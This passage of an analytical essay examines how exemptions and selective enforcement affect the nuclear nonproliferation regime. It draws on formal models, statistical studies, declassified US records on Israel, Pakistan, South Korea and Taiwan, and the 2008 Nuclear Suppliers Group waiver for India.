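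The theory behind this test is also muddled. He first argues that when punishing outsiders becomes more expensive, the nuclear powers will want fewer outsiders and so will bring more countries in. He then predicts the opposite, that more expensive punishment leaves more countries out because the rewards on offer no longer persuade them to join. The first prediction could be true if the nuclear powers raise their rewards to compensate, and the second if they don't, which he says is what happened after 1977. But then the slump is weak support for the theory, because a rise would have fit it just as well.

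### Two enforcers with allies of their own

Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single actor. In their 2015 article, "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime", the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman set out to explain why two hostile superpowers enforced the same rule. Reviewers discuss it and three other articles in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017).

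In Coe and Vaynman's game-theoretic model, most countries give up nuclear weapons willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. A few want weapons regardless, and the superpowers have to stop them. Coercion takes substantial resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only while few countries are this determined. The willing countries stay willing only if they expect the superpowers to stop the others, since restraint would otherwise leave them at a disadvantage.

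The superpowers must also be able to rely on each other. If Washington alone restrained its allies, Moscow could gain by letting its own clients arm. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain states. They date it to the 1960s, before which each superpower had seen advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's account, both changed course after France and China acquired the bomb and became more troublesome allies.

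A superpower therefore risks a good deal by exempting its own ally. The other superpower may treat the exemption as a breach of the understanding and respond by helping its own client or by leaving coercion to its rival. Some willing countries may conclude that restraint no longer protects them. The exempting superpower also ends up with a nuclear-armed ally that is harder to control, so it has selfish reasons to refuse the exemption. The model predicts that such exemptions will be rare, and that one the rival superpower accepts will do less harm than one it resents.

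The historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that the model divides the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states and pays too little attention to change over time. He thinks this makes it hard to explain why both superpowers ignored some nuclear programmes and opposed others, or changed their minds about the same country. He cites Balazs Szalontai's research on Soviet policy towards India. In 1967 and 1968 Moscow resented Indian criticism of the NPT because it feared that West Germany would follow India's example. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test of a nuclear device. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear-armed India might help to balance China. Moscow's response in 1974 comes close to an allied exemption by one of the two supposed enforcers.

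Nuti also doubts that troublesome allies caused the change of course in the 1960s. He attributes it mainly to the growing Soviet ability to strike the United States, which gave both governments a reason to stabilise Europe and keep Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. If he is right, enforcement depends on what else the great powers need at the time, and we should expect more exemptions whenever they badly need partners. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another historian in the forum, asks how the superpowers' earlier cooperation in creating the IAEA in the 1950s fits the story.

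Julia Macdonald finds the model persuasive for the Cold War but asks how far it applies afterwards. She notes that enforcement is becoming a greater burden for the United States alone, and wonders whether China will want to collude as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power competition is eroding the cooperation on which the nuclear rules depended. It is unclear whether this makes exemptions more harmful. If the great powers no longer have an understanding, there is none for an exemption to break, but the willing countries then have fewer other reasons to expect enforcement.

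### Who gets punished

Neither model shows whether enforcers actually treat friendly states more leniently. Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* examines which states faced punishment for seeking or having nuclear weapons between 1957 and 2001. Each of its roughly 30,000 observations pairs a potential punisher with a state that had a weapons programme or weapons in a given year. Kaplow counted two kinds of punishment: sanctions on strategic materials, threatened or imposed, and attacks on nuclear facilities, considered or carried out. Sanctions appear in only about 0.6 percent of the observations and attacks in about 0.1 percent.

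Kaplow wanted to know whether a good general record protects a violator. Using membership data on 22 nuclear agreements, he gave every state a yearly score for its support of nonproliferation. He adapted a method that political scientists use to infer legislators' views from their votes, which allows some agreements to be more informative than others. A simple count would have given an obscure regional protocol the same weight as the NPT, and would not have distinguished states that refused to join agreements from states that had few to join.

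Violators with high scores faced less punishment. Among pairs with at least a modest risk of punishment, a score one standard deviation above the average, rather than one below, was associated with a drop of about 9 percentage points in the chance of sanctions and about 10 points in the chance that a government considered an attack. The scores also improved predictions of sanctions in data that Kaplow had held back from the model. His explanation is that other governments expect a violator with a good record to be easier to persuade, and less dangerous if persuasion fails. Such enforcement is selective, but it need not be favouritism, because the reasons for it concern the violation and its likely consequences.

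The evidence on alliances is much weaker. Having a nuclear-armed ally significantly reduced a violator's risk of punishment in only two of the eight models. In one of the others, the estimated effect was more sanctions. The variable is also a poor measure of allied exemptions, because it takes the same value whether the potential punisher is the violator's protector or the protector's worst enemy.

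Votes in the UN General Assembly come closer to measuring friendship between two states. In all eight of Kaplow's models, a government was less likely to punish a violator whose votes resembled its own. This is the study's best evidence that states spare their friends, although like-minded governments may also have less to fear from each other's weapons.

With other factors held constant, including the wider treaty record, the odds of facing sanctions were at least four times as high for NPT members with weapons programmes as for non-members. Many legal scholars would expect this, because a member that seeks weapons is breaking a promise. The difference also means that India, Israel and Pakistan, which never signed the treaty, faced less risk of sanctions for building weapons than a member would have faced for trying to build them.

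The scores suggest that a state can lead enforcement without an exemplary record of its own. The United States ranked 27th in 1990 and 111th in 2010. Its score had hardly changed since the early 1980s, while other states kept joining agreements.

### Whether violations spread

Punishing or sparing one state matters for the norm if other states change their behaviour in response. Kaplow's 2014 paper tests part of this. Its theory resembles the ten-state model. Each state requires a certain level of compliance from the others and starts to cheat when it believes compliance has fallen below that level. A treaty can decline in this way until it becomes what he calls a zombie institution, which still exists but no longer constrains anyone. The process can also run in reverse, as years without violations make everyone more confident.

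He used data on NPT members from 1968 to 2010, leaving out the five recognised nuclear powers, and counted a member as a violator in any year it had a weapons programme. He measured the treaty's recent record by the change in the number of violators over three years. For each additional violator, the odds that any given member had a programme roughly doubled. Periods of one and five years gave similar results.

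The effect appeared only after about a quarter of the members had accepted full inspections. Governments learn very little from a lack of discovered violations when inspections are weak. Under strong inspections, every discovery gives governments new information, which is one reason a government that learns of a violation might keep it secret.

The size of the effect is doubtful. Kaplow's measure of the trend counts every member with a programme in the current year, so a state that starts one also worsens the record that is supposed to explain its decision. There were never more than a handful of violators at once, so a single state can shift the figure considerably. A regional war or a new supplier of technology could also push several states towards weapons in the same few years without any of them reacting to the others.

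He also found that NPT members that had a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state were more likely than other members to have a weapons programme, which fits poorly with the idea that protection keeps allies compliant. Verdier found that guarantees made countries ratify sooner. These findings can both be true if allies signed under pressure and some of them then hedged. The link between pacts and weapons programmes could also arise because threatened states tend to seek both protectors and weapons, or because allies expected their protector to tolerate a weapons programme. The statistics do not distinguish between these explanations.

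*Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Kaplow's later book, again finds that the regime's record affects compliance, using Japan as a case. Japanese officials considered nuclear weapons several times after China's first test in 1964. As Kaplow recounts, they warned American representatives that tests by India or others could lead Japan to seek its own deterrent. India tested in 1974, but Japan still ratified the NPT two years later, after concluding that American protection served it better. In 1994 and 1995 a Japanese defence study again rejected nuclear weapons, partly because of the harm that a breakdown of the nonproliferation regime would do. Japan paid attention to other states' conduct, but American protection seems to have mattered more.

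In a review of Kaplow (2022), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf lists inconsistent enforcement among the features that have made the nuclear nonproliferation regime less constraining. He also agrees with the book that the regime is "both successful and fragile". A fragile regime can still succeed because most states have little desire for nuclear weapons.

The ten-state model can show this with different costs. Seven states now have a cost of 1, and the other three have costs of 8, 9 and 10. If the state with cost 10 is exempt and the expected sanction falls to 1 as before, the states with costs of 9 and 8 leave, and then the unravelling stops. Seven of the ten states still comply, so the ban looks fairly healthy by membership count, but it has lost every state that seriously wanted the weapon.

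### Why the data cannot settle the question

None of these studies has a variable for exemptions. Kaplow measures the NPT's record by counting violations by members, so the 2008 waiver for India, which had never joined, could not appear in his data. The data cover the first two years after the waiver, but a programme started in response to it is unlikely to have become visible by then.

The number of cases is also small. Apart from the five recognised nuclear powers, Kaplow counts eighteen states that have sought nuclear weapons since 1940, nine of them while they were NPT members. The 30,000 observations in his enforcement study describe the same few programmes repeatedly, from the viewpoint of different potential punishers, so one episode can dominate a result. For example, pairs of democracies appear more prone to sanctions than other pairs, but the effect disappears if India and Pakistan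 are left out, because many democracies threatened both with sanctions after their nuclear tests in 1998. When he restricted the analysis to attacks that had actually begun, he found no significant results for his main variables.

States also choose which treaties to join. Verdier's evidence suggests that countries with weak rivalries joined the NPT soonest, and many of them would have stayed non-nuclear anyway. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence of whether enforcement works. An exemption could weaken enforcement considerably without changing what most members do.

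Data on sanctions omit the threats that succeed, because a government that gives up its plans for fear of sanctions does not have them imposed on it. Nicholas Miller made this argument in a 2014 article, "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions". He argued that from the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes, so the sanctions Washington imposed fell mainly on governments that had less to lose and were unlikely to give in. The dependent countries are largely America's friends. If Miller is right, exempting one friend therefore weakens the threat where it works best, and the damage would be a programme that another friend starts years later.

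The ten-state model also shows how a leading state's caution in choosing whom to exempt can mislead researchers. A careful government would exempt State 10 only if it believed the other states would still expect a sanction of at least 2. A researcher who studied a hundred such exemptions would find that none did harm, but would learn nothing about the effect of an exemption that lowered the expected sanction to 1.

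The estimates may also be out of date. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, argue that American nonproliferation policy, which has used coercion against allies as well as adversaries, is becoming less effective. If so, other states now expect less punishment than they did during most of the years in these datasets, and an exemption that was safe in 1980 could be harmful today. The result of the ten-state model depends on what governments expected to happen to violators, which none of the datasets measures. The best evidence of these expectations is officials' correspondence from the time.

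## Declassified records: hidden exemptions and allies who were refused

Officials who considered excusing a partner often recorded how they expected other states to react, and some of those records are now public. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson (2018) used American records to examine why the United States, the main enforcer of the rule against new nuclear arsenals, kept quiet about several other countries' weapons programmes. They argue that publicising a violation can itself harm the rule.

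### When an enforcer hides a breach

Most scholars of international institutions expect exposing violations to help, because it puts pressure on the violator and reassures other states that they would hear about cheating. Carnegie and Carson describe two ways it can backfire. In their pessimism mechanism, states learn that violations are more common than they thought, and so expect less disgrace for violating the rules themselves. In their threat mechanism, a state learns that a neighbour is arming and arms in self-defence.

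The model has three states. One may be building a bomb, the enforcer can see whether it is, and the third cannot. The enforcer either reveals a violation or hides it. An exposed violator gives up its bomb program if the enforcer has enough leverage over it. The third state then decides whether to arm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying unarmed rather than arming leaves the third state better off by 3 if its neighbour is unarmed, but worse off by 4 if its neighbour is armed. If the enforcer announces that the neighbour has a bomb and the enforcer cannot remove it, the third state arms. If the enforcer is silent, the third state stays unarmed as long as it puts the chance of a hidden bomb below 3/7, or about 43 percent. The enforcer therefore hides a breach when it cannot reverse it and the third state would arm if told but not if left guessing. It publicises all other breaches,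 because hiding them has a small downside and no benefit.

The third state knows all this, so it draws conclusions from the enforcer's silence. If half the states in the neighbour's position want a bomb and the enforcer can stop half of those, then out of four such states, two do not want the bomb, one gives it up after exposure, and one builds it in secret. When the enforcer is silent, the chance of a bomb is therefore one in three, and the third state stays unarmed. If the enforcer could stop nobody, the chance would be one in two, and the third state would arm even if its neighbour had done nothing. In this model, silence about one partner keeps the third state unarmed only if the enforcer is known to stop enough others.

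Carnegie and Carson sketch a repeated version of their model in which the third state gathers outside information until it no longer believes the enforcer. In this version, secrecy prevents some proliferation in the short run but reduces the enforcer's credibility later.

The formal model supports only half of the argument. It assumes that a state's willingness to comply does not depend on how many others comply, which rules out the pessimism mechanism. Carnegie and Carson rely on sociological research and the documents for that mechanism.

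### Thirteen programmes

They examined thirteen cases of secret nuclear programmes since 1968, counting Iraq before and after 1990 separately. Washington hid what it knew in five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. They find that in each of these cases, officials thought they could not stop the programme and that other states might copy it. Washington shared its information in the other eight. It expected pressure to work on South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea, Libya, Algeria and Iraq after 1990. It did not expect to stop Brazil or Argentina, but it saw little risk that others would follow them. Those two cases count against the simpler explanation that Washington hides whatever it cannot stop, to avoid looking weak.

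In a classified 1975 review, CIA analysts recommended delaying the debut of new nuclear powers because other states would react less to a suspected bomb than to a demonstrated one. Another classified review ten years later concluded that the non-proliferation regime had withstood India's 1974 test because India's status was ambiguous, so that "members can pretend nothing has happened". Neither review was written for the public, which makes them better evidence of what officials believed than speeches.

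The obvious rival explanation is that Washington covered for its friends and exposed its enemies. Carnegie and Carson answer that India and Iraq were not American allies. This is a good answer for India but a weaker one for Iraq, because Washington wanted more trade and better relations with Baghdad in the 1980s and began exposing Iraq in 1990, when it threatened Kuwait. Some of their classifications are also generous. They count South Africa as hidden, although the United States publicly took credit for stopping a South African test in 1977, and South Korea as exposed, although American officials leaked to newspapers instead of criticizing it openly.

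### Israel and the understanding of 1969

In early 1960 an American diplomat riding in an Israeli helicopter noticed a large construction site in the Negev desert, according to Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026). An American intelligence report that year concluded that the site, near Dimona, was for weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* adds that in February 1967 Israeli sources told the US embassy that a reprocessing plant there was finished or nearly so. Israel had a nuclear device by the end of that year, but the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) shows that American officials did not realize how close Israel was until 1968 and 1969.

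In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, tried and failed to make the sale of F-4 Phantom jets to Israel conditional on its signing the NPT. Israel had promised since 1965 not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and Warnke asked what that meant. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, thought that a country introduced a weapon by testing or publicly acknowledging it. Warnke thought that having all the parts was enough. They left the disagreement unresolved, which allowed Israel to build nuclear weapons as long as it did not test or publicly acknowledge them.

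Burr and Cohen (2014), in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program*, published records of the new Nixon administration's internal argument over Israel's nuclear program. Nearly every senior official wanted Israel to sign the NPT and stop the program. The State Department preferred to begin with persuasion, while the Pentagon wanted heavy pressure from the start. In July 1969 David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, warned that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" with it.

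Five days later Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, set out the arguments for and against settling for secrecy in his *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*. He wrote that delivering the jets in return for Israeli silence would leave Washington with an "indefensible record", given its professed wish to limit proliferation. But he also argued that the international consequences would begin only when the public knew, and that secrecy was perhaps the one thing the United States could still obtain, since it could not control the programme and Israel might already have the bomb.

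His colleagues warned that Arab governments might respond by asking for a Soviet nuclear guarantee or eventually building their own weapons, and that India, Japan and Sweden might find it harder to forgo nuclear weapons. Some officials hoped that if Israel's arsenal stayed secret, other countries might hold off for at least five to ten years.

The jets were Washington's main source of leverage, but withholding them would have been awkward. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts* reported from later releases that cancelling the sale would have been politically disastrous at home. Kissinger also saw that Washington would have to reveal the arsenal itself to explain a cancellation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nixon was concerned over Israeli nukes*.

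Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage. On 26 September 1969 he met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone, and no record of what they agreed has surfaced in either country. Later documents suggest that she promised Israel would not test a nuclear weapon or declare that it had one, and that he stopped pressing her. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of that conversation, Israel did not intend to sign the NPT. The White House then ended the annual American visits to Dimona. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced that it did.

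Several of Nixon's advisers thought silence would protect the NPT, but he left no account of his own reasons for it. He does not seem to have cared much about the treaty, since in February 1969 his White House had forbidden the agencies to plan any pressure on other countries to sign it. The record also complicates the model's first condition, that the enforcer cannot reverse the breach. Kissinger wrote that no Israeli prime minister could give up the weapons, but the Pentagon thought serious pressure was worth trying, and Nixon ruled out the strongest form of it. His decision not to try very hard was part of the reason the United States could not stop Israel.

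### What silence bought and what it cost

These papers show what officials feared, but not what Egypt or Japan would have done if Nixon had announced the Israeli bomb in 1969.

Later disclosures partly test whether the officials of 1969 were right about the danger. The New York Times reported Israel's arsenal in 1970. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, gave the British press detailed evidence. In 2008 the US government released a 1974 intelligence estimate that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. No country is known to have started a weapons programme because of any of these disclosures. The officials may have exaggerated the danger. Or secrecy may have protected the NPT until it could withstand disclosure, since the treaty was much stronger in 1986 than in 1969. The 2008 release drew little reaction, which is harder to reconcile with Farrell and Finnemore's theory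 that official documents force governments to react.

Every Arab state eventually joined the treaty despite Israel's arsenal. Egypt ratified in 1981, and the rest had joined by the end of the 1990s. Iraq and Libya secretly sought nuclear weapons while they were members, but both had motives besides Israel. Iraq feared Iran, and Carnegie and Carson attribute Libya's programme largely to Muammar Gaddafi's wish to improve his image at home.

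Israel's exemption did its clearest harm in the treaty's diplomacy. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely. Egypt and other Arab states objected to making permanent a treaty that bound them but not Israel. To win them over, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution that called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The resolution urged every state in the region to join the NPT and accept full inspections, but did not name Israel. The members then extended the treaty without a vote.

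Arab governments had an old grievance, and the resolution gave them a commitment they could hold its sponsors to. In 2010 the NPT's members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012. Late in 2012 the United States announced that the conference was postponed, and in 2013 Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest. At the 2015 review conference, the draft final document would have had the UN Secretary-General convene the conference on the zone by March 2016, whether or not Israel had agreed to its terms. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected this, and the review ended without an agreed document. Many states also disliked the draft's weak language on disarmament but had been ready to accept it, so 2015 is the one failed review that can fairly be traced to a particular exemption.

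The lack of a final document changes little on its own, but Egypt's refusals are more serious. Egypt has declined to accept the Additional Protocol or join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it has justified both decisions by pointing to Israel's position outside the NPT. Egypt may prefer to keep its options open, but inspectors' access to Egypt and its chemical weapons status both affect safety, and Israel's position gives it an argument that many other governments accept.

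In May 2026, during the war with Iran, thirty House Democrats asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to acknowledge Israel's nuclear arsenal. They pointed out that Washington openly discusses the arsenals of India, Pakistan and North Korea (i24NEWS, *30 House Democrats Demand Transparency on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities Amid Iran War*, 2026). They also argued that the American policy of silence "makes coherent nonproliferation policy in the Middle East impossible" (quoted in Hernandez, *Dozens of US House Democrats demand Trump disclose details*, 2026). Officials had defended the same silence in 1969 as a way to stop proliferation in the region.

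### Pakistan and the annual certificate

The United States could not exempt Pakistan simply by staying silent, because American law required sanctions. The Carter administration cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed to supply the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. In 1981 Congress allowed President Reagan to waive the sanctions for six years, and he offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in military and economic aid.

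The Pressler Amendment, which Congress passed in 1985, allowed US aid to Pakistan to continue only if the President certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. American intelligence judged in 1986 that Pakistan could produce one. Reagan continued to certify, and George H. W. Bush did the same in 1989. In October 1990, twenty months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify and most aid stopped.

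Carnegie and Carson found officials who feared an open Pakistani bomb for the reasons their theory gives. One wrote of trying to limit any stockpile to what Pakistan could build "covertly rather than overtly", and others expected India to respond and the whole policy to collapse once there were two new nuclear states. But Carnegie and Carson concede that these fears were not the only reason for concealment, since an honest certificate would have cut off aid and angered Islamabad. They also say that Washington had settled on concealment before the Soviet invasion, which would count against the alliance explanation. Their own notes weaken this claim, because they record that the United States did not try to hide the programme before 1980 and gave France intelligence to stop the sale of a plant.

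The timing of the cut-off fits the alliance explanation better. By 1990 Pakistan's programme was harder to reverse than ever and India was no less likely to react, so the model would have predicted further concealment. But Pakistan had become less useful as an ally, although fresh evidence of its nuclear progress also made another certificate harder to sign.

Dalton (2026) points out in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* that Pakistan's programme later supplied technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya. This is probably the largest harm to follow any of the exemptions in these records, and it did not depend on anyone's view of American double standards. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer behind most of the sales, could sell centrifuges because Pakistan had learned to build them. It is unclear whether sanctions would have prevented that, since Pakistan wanted the bomb badly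 enough to risk its ties with the West, and earlier sanctions had not stopped it.

### South Korea and Taiwan

In the same decades Washington refused exemptions to two partners that depended on it for their defence. In 1975 American officials found that South Korea was working towards a nuclear weapon and feared that North Korea and Japan would respond. They advised a "direct, early, and firm approach". Washington made loans for South Korea's nuclear industry conditional on ratification of the NPT and threatened to withdraw its security guarantee, nuclear cooperation and 225 million dollars a year in military assistance. South Korea suspended talks on a French reprocessing plant in January 1976 and its weapons programme that December.

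The United States twice pressed Taiwan to give up its nuclear weapons programme. In the 1970s an American team that inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites found strong circumstantial evidence, which IAEA inspectors had missed, that Taiwan had diverted and reprocessed used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to cut off fuel, demanded the return of all plutonium of American origin, and hinted that arms sales and the security guarantee were at risk. Taiwan gave up the programme in 1976, resumed it in 1987, and gave it up again in 1988 after American officials confronted it with their intelligence.

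Friendship with Washington therefore did not protect a weapons programme. If anything, the partners with firmer American defence commitments fared worse.

| | Israel, 1969 | Pakistan, 1981–1990 | South Korea, 1975–76 | Taiwan, 1976 and 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a bomb | Probably had one | Years away in 1981, capable by 1986 | Early; no reprocessing plant | Early; very small-scale reprocessing |
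| Dependence on Washington | Wanted jets, but stronger than its neighbours | Wanted arms and money; had no guarantee against India | Security guarantee, aid, loans, trade | Arms, reactor fuel, trade |
| Cost to Washington of pressing | High in domestic politics | High while the Afghan war lasted | Moderate | Moderate |
| Bound by the NPT | No | No | Ratified in 1975, under pressure | Yes |

Dependence explains much of the difference, as Miller's argument about sanctions would predict. Israel wanted the Phantoms, but Kissinger's memorandum includes the judgement that Israel could defeat any Arab attack for the foreseeable future without nuclear weapons. South Korea could not be nearly as confident about facing the North alone.

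Dependence on the United States cannot fully explain which allies were exempted. Pakistan needed American money and arms throughout the 1980s, but Washington chose not to use them as leverage because it needed Pakistan too. The outcome depended on which side had less to lose from a break. Progress towards a bomb cannot be the whole explanation either, since Pakistan received its waiver in 1981, when it was still years from a weapon. Four cases are too few to separate these causes, because the refused partners were both more dependent and less advanced, and Washington also had less to lose by pressing them.

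These refusals may have helped make the silence about Israel and Pakistan tolerable, since in the model an enforcer can hide some failures only if it has enough successes. The documents cannot confirm this. That would require the papers of governments that considered building a bomb but decided against it after seeing what had happened to South Korea and Taiwan.

The same leverage may now be weakening. Dalton lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as friendly states where people openly debate nuclear weapons, and says that many of Washington's friends no longer consider it a reliable protector. An ally that expects to lose American protection anyway has less to fear from a threat to withdraw it. American officials reasoned differently about Taiwan in 1982, five years before it restarted its programme. They thought its doubts about the American commitment would make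 it more careful, because a secret programme might end its remaining protection sooner.

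## The 2008 nuclear trade exemption for India, before and after

In 1985 a classified American review concluded that the nonproliferation regime had survived partly because India's nuclear status was ambiguous. India ended that ambiguity with its 1998 nuclear tests. On 6 September 2008 the 45 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) publicly waived one of their main conditions of sale for India alone. Critics and defenders had spent three years predicting the consequences, and most of those predictions can now be checked.

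### The rule and India's offer

In 1992, NSG members agreed not to sell reactors, fuel or related equipment to any country outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states unless it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel kept their weapons plants closed to inspectors, so they did not meet this condition. Kerr (2010), in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a report for Congress, points out that the NPT does not expressly forbid nuclear trade with countries outside the treaty. But the treaty's members endorsed the suppliers' condition at their conferences in 1995 and 2000.

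Suppliers had already made exceptions for Tarapur, an Indian power station built by American firms. France supplied its fuel until 1995, and then China, which had not yet joined the NSG, took over. Russia sold fuel from 2001 under a safety exception, but stopped in 2004 because other NSG members objected strongly.

In July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would work to open nuclear trade with India. Bush wanted India as a partner and a counterweight to China. In return, India offered to separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civil ones to inspection. India's Ministry of External Affairs set out the plan in *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006). Of the 22 power reactors running or under construction, 14 would be under permanent safeguards by 2014, raising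 the safeguarded share of reactor capacity from 19 to 65 percent.

These figures overstate the concession. Kerr counts six of the 14 as already under safeguards, including two large Russian reactors at Kudankulam that account for much of the rise in capacity. The eight reactors that India newly opened to inspection have a combined capacity of 1,760 megawatts, compared with 2,400 for the eight it kept closed, which Varadarajan (2006) names in *Nuclear separation plan*. India also kept inspectors out of its enrichment plants and its fast breeder reactors, a type that can produce plutonium suitable for weapons. It reserved the sole right to decide whether any future reactor was civilian.

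India's other promises included continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests, controlling exports and not selling enrichment technology to countries that lacked it. India was already doing all of this, and its embassy described these promises as restatements of existing policy. The new elements were the additional safeguards and an Additional Protocol for the civil plants. The Protocol came into force in July 2014.

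### How the waiver passed

In 2006 Congress tried to protect the NSG by passing the Hyde Act, which allowed an agreement with India only if the NSG first approved the trade by consensus. The Bush administration took an American draft to the group in August 2008. Squassoni (2008) reports in *Missed Opportunity* that other members proposed more than fifty amendments and the meeting ended without a decision. The members met again two weeks later and adopted a text with about a dozen changes, which she calls superficial.

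American pressure explains much of the difference. *Nonproliferation Policy Crossroads* (Warburg, 2012) describes how Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice lobbied foreign governments by telephone through the night. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted six governments that had openly opposed the deal.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver, *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), allows members to sell nuclear equipment and fuel to India for safeguarded civil plants. Members must tell each other about the transfers they approve. If India tests a weapon, sales do not stop automatically. The waiver only allows a member to call for consultations if it thinks circumstances require them, although American law gives the United States its own grounds for ending cooperation after a test.

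Congress had less leverage because the NSG had already opened the Indian market. Rejecting the agreement would have kept out American companies but not French or Russian ones. The House approved it 298 to 117 and the Senate 86 to 13, within four weeks of the NSG's decision.

### What each side expected

The two sides disagreed about most of the likely effects:

- *Pakistan.* Critics feared that China would use the Indian case to justify selling reactors to Pakistan. Rice told senators in 2006 that China would need the consent of every NSG member and that she did not expect it to succeed.
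- *Iran and North Korea.* Representative Edward Markey said that Iran, North Korea and Pakistan would be the next to "march through the broken glass".
- *Other suppliers.* Critics expected exporters to take their own commitments less seriously. Robert Joseph, a senior State Department official, was convinced that the regime would "emerge stronger".
- *Indian weapons.* Critics argued that imported uranium for power stations would leave more Indian uranium for bombs. The administration said it had no evidence that India planned to use it that way.
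- *Members of the NPT.* Critics thought that states that had given up nuclear weapons would feel cheated and refuse further restrictions, such as the Additional Protocol. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, thought the deal neutral because it gave India no new legal status.

Comparing the years before and after 2008 can show that a predicted event did not happen, but it is much weaker evidence that the waiver caused an event that did happen. To judge cause, it helps to know when a change occurred, what reasons governments gave for it, and whether they had wanted to make it anyway.

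### Chinese reactors for Pakistan

When China joined the NSG in 2004, it said it would continue some existing business with Pakistan. According to Squassoni's *The U.S.-Indian Deal and Its Impact*, this included support and fuel for two power reactors at Chashma, one running and one not yet begun, and heavy water and safety services for an existing power plant at Karachi. It did not include any other new reactors. By 2010 China planned to build two more, which Squassoni said would be a blatant violation of the guidelines.

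China went ahead with the two reactors at Chashma, which started up in 2016 and 2017. Two larger ones followed at Karachi in 2021 and 2022, and construction of another began at Chashma at the end of 2024. The NSG approved none of these five reactors, and none was on China's 2004 list. Rice was right that the rules required China to get the group's consent, but she was wrong to think this would stop it.

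China's reactor sales to Pakistan are the critics' most successful prediction, but the waiver's part in them is unclear. China had been supplying Pakistan long before 2008, and it has defended the sales mainly as a continuation of older agreements, an argument that does not depend on the Indian precedent. However, China had left these reactors off its 2004 list, and its plans for them became public only after the waiver. The United States was also in a weak position to object, having just had the same condition waived for India. The waiver probably made the sales easier to get away with, but some would probably have happened anyway, because China wanted customers and Pakistan needed electricity.

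Pakistan cited the precedent from the start. In March 2006 its foreign ministry said Pakistan had "the same claim and expectation" as India. The United States refused, largely because A. Q. Khan's sales of nuclear technology had come to light two years earlier. *Taking stock* (Ghoshroy, 2016) cites reports that President Obama turned down another Pakistani request in 2015 but offered to seek a more limited waiver.

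### Iran, North Korea and the other suppliers

Iranian negotiators cited India's treatment when they resisted UN sanctions, according to Warburg. But Iran's dispute with the IAEA began before the waiver, and the Security Council still imposed its harshest sanctions yet on Iran in June 2010, with Russia and China voting in favor.

The deal also brought Washington some support against Iran. In September 2005, two months after Bush and Singh announced the deal, India voted with the United States when the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Most non-aligned members of the board abstained. India voted with the United States again in February 2006, when the board reported Iran to the Security Council. A week before that vote, the American ambassador had publicly warned that Congress would not approve the nuclear deal if India did not support the United States. These votes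 are among the clearest nonproliferation benefits of the deal, although India had its own reasons for not wanting another nuclear power nearby.

North Korea gives the critics no support. It had left the NPT and tested a bomb before the NSG voted.

Other suppliers changed their policies quickly, and Russia did so before the waiver was granted. In February 2006, days before Bush arrived in Delhi, it told the NSG that it would again fuel the Tarapur power station. Squassoni counts this as the deal's first collateral damage, and the timing supports her, but the United States had promised India the previous summer that it would encourage its partners to consider supplying Tarapur.

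Kerr's report shows that by October 2010 India had concluded nuclear agreements or memoranda with eight countries besides the United States: France, Russia, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Mongolia, Argentina, Britain and Canada. Canada had supplied technology that India misused for its 1974 test. Japan and Australia had their own policies against nuclear cooperation with India, but both later dropped them. CISS, a think-tank in Islamabad, now counts 14 agreements.

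The waiver plainly caused most of this, because NSG members could not have made such sales under the old condition. But the waiver was meant to allow these agreements, so they are not by themselves evidence that suppliers had become careless. Russia, for example, changed its export law in 2009 to allow sales to India, but only for plants under safeguards.

### Uranium for power and for bombs

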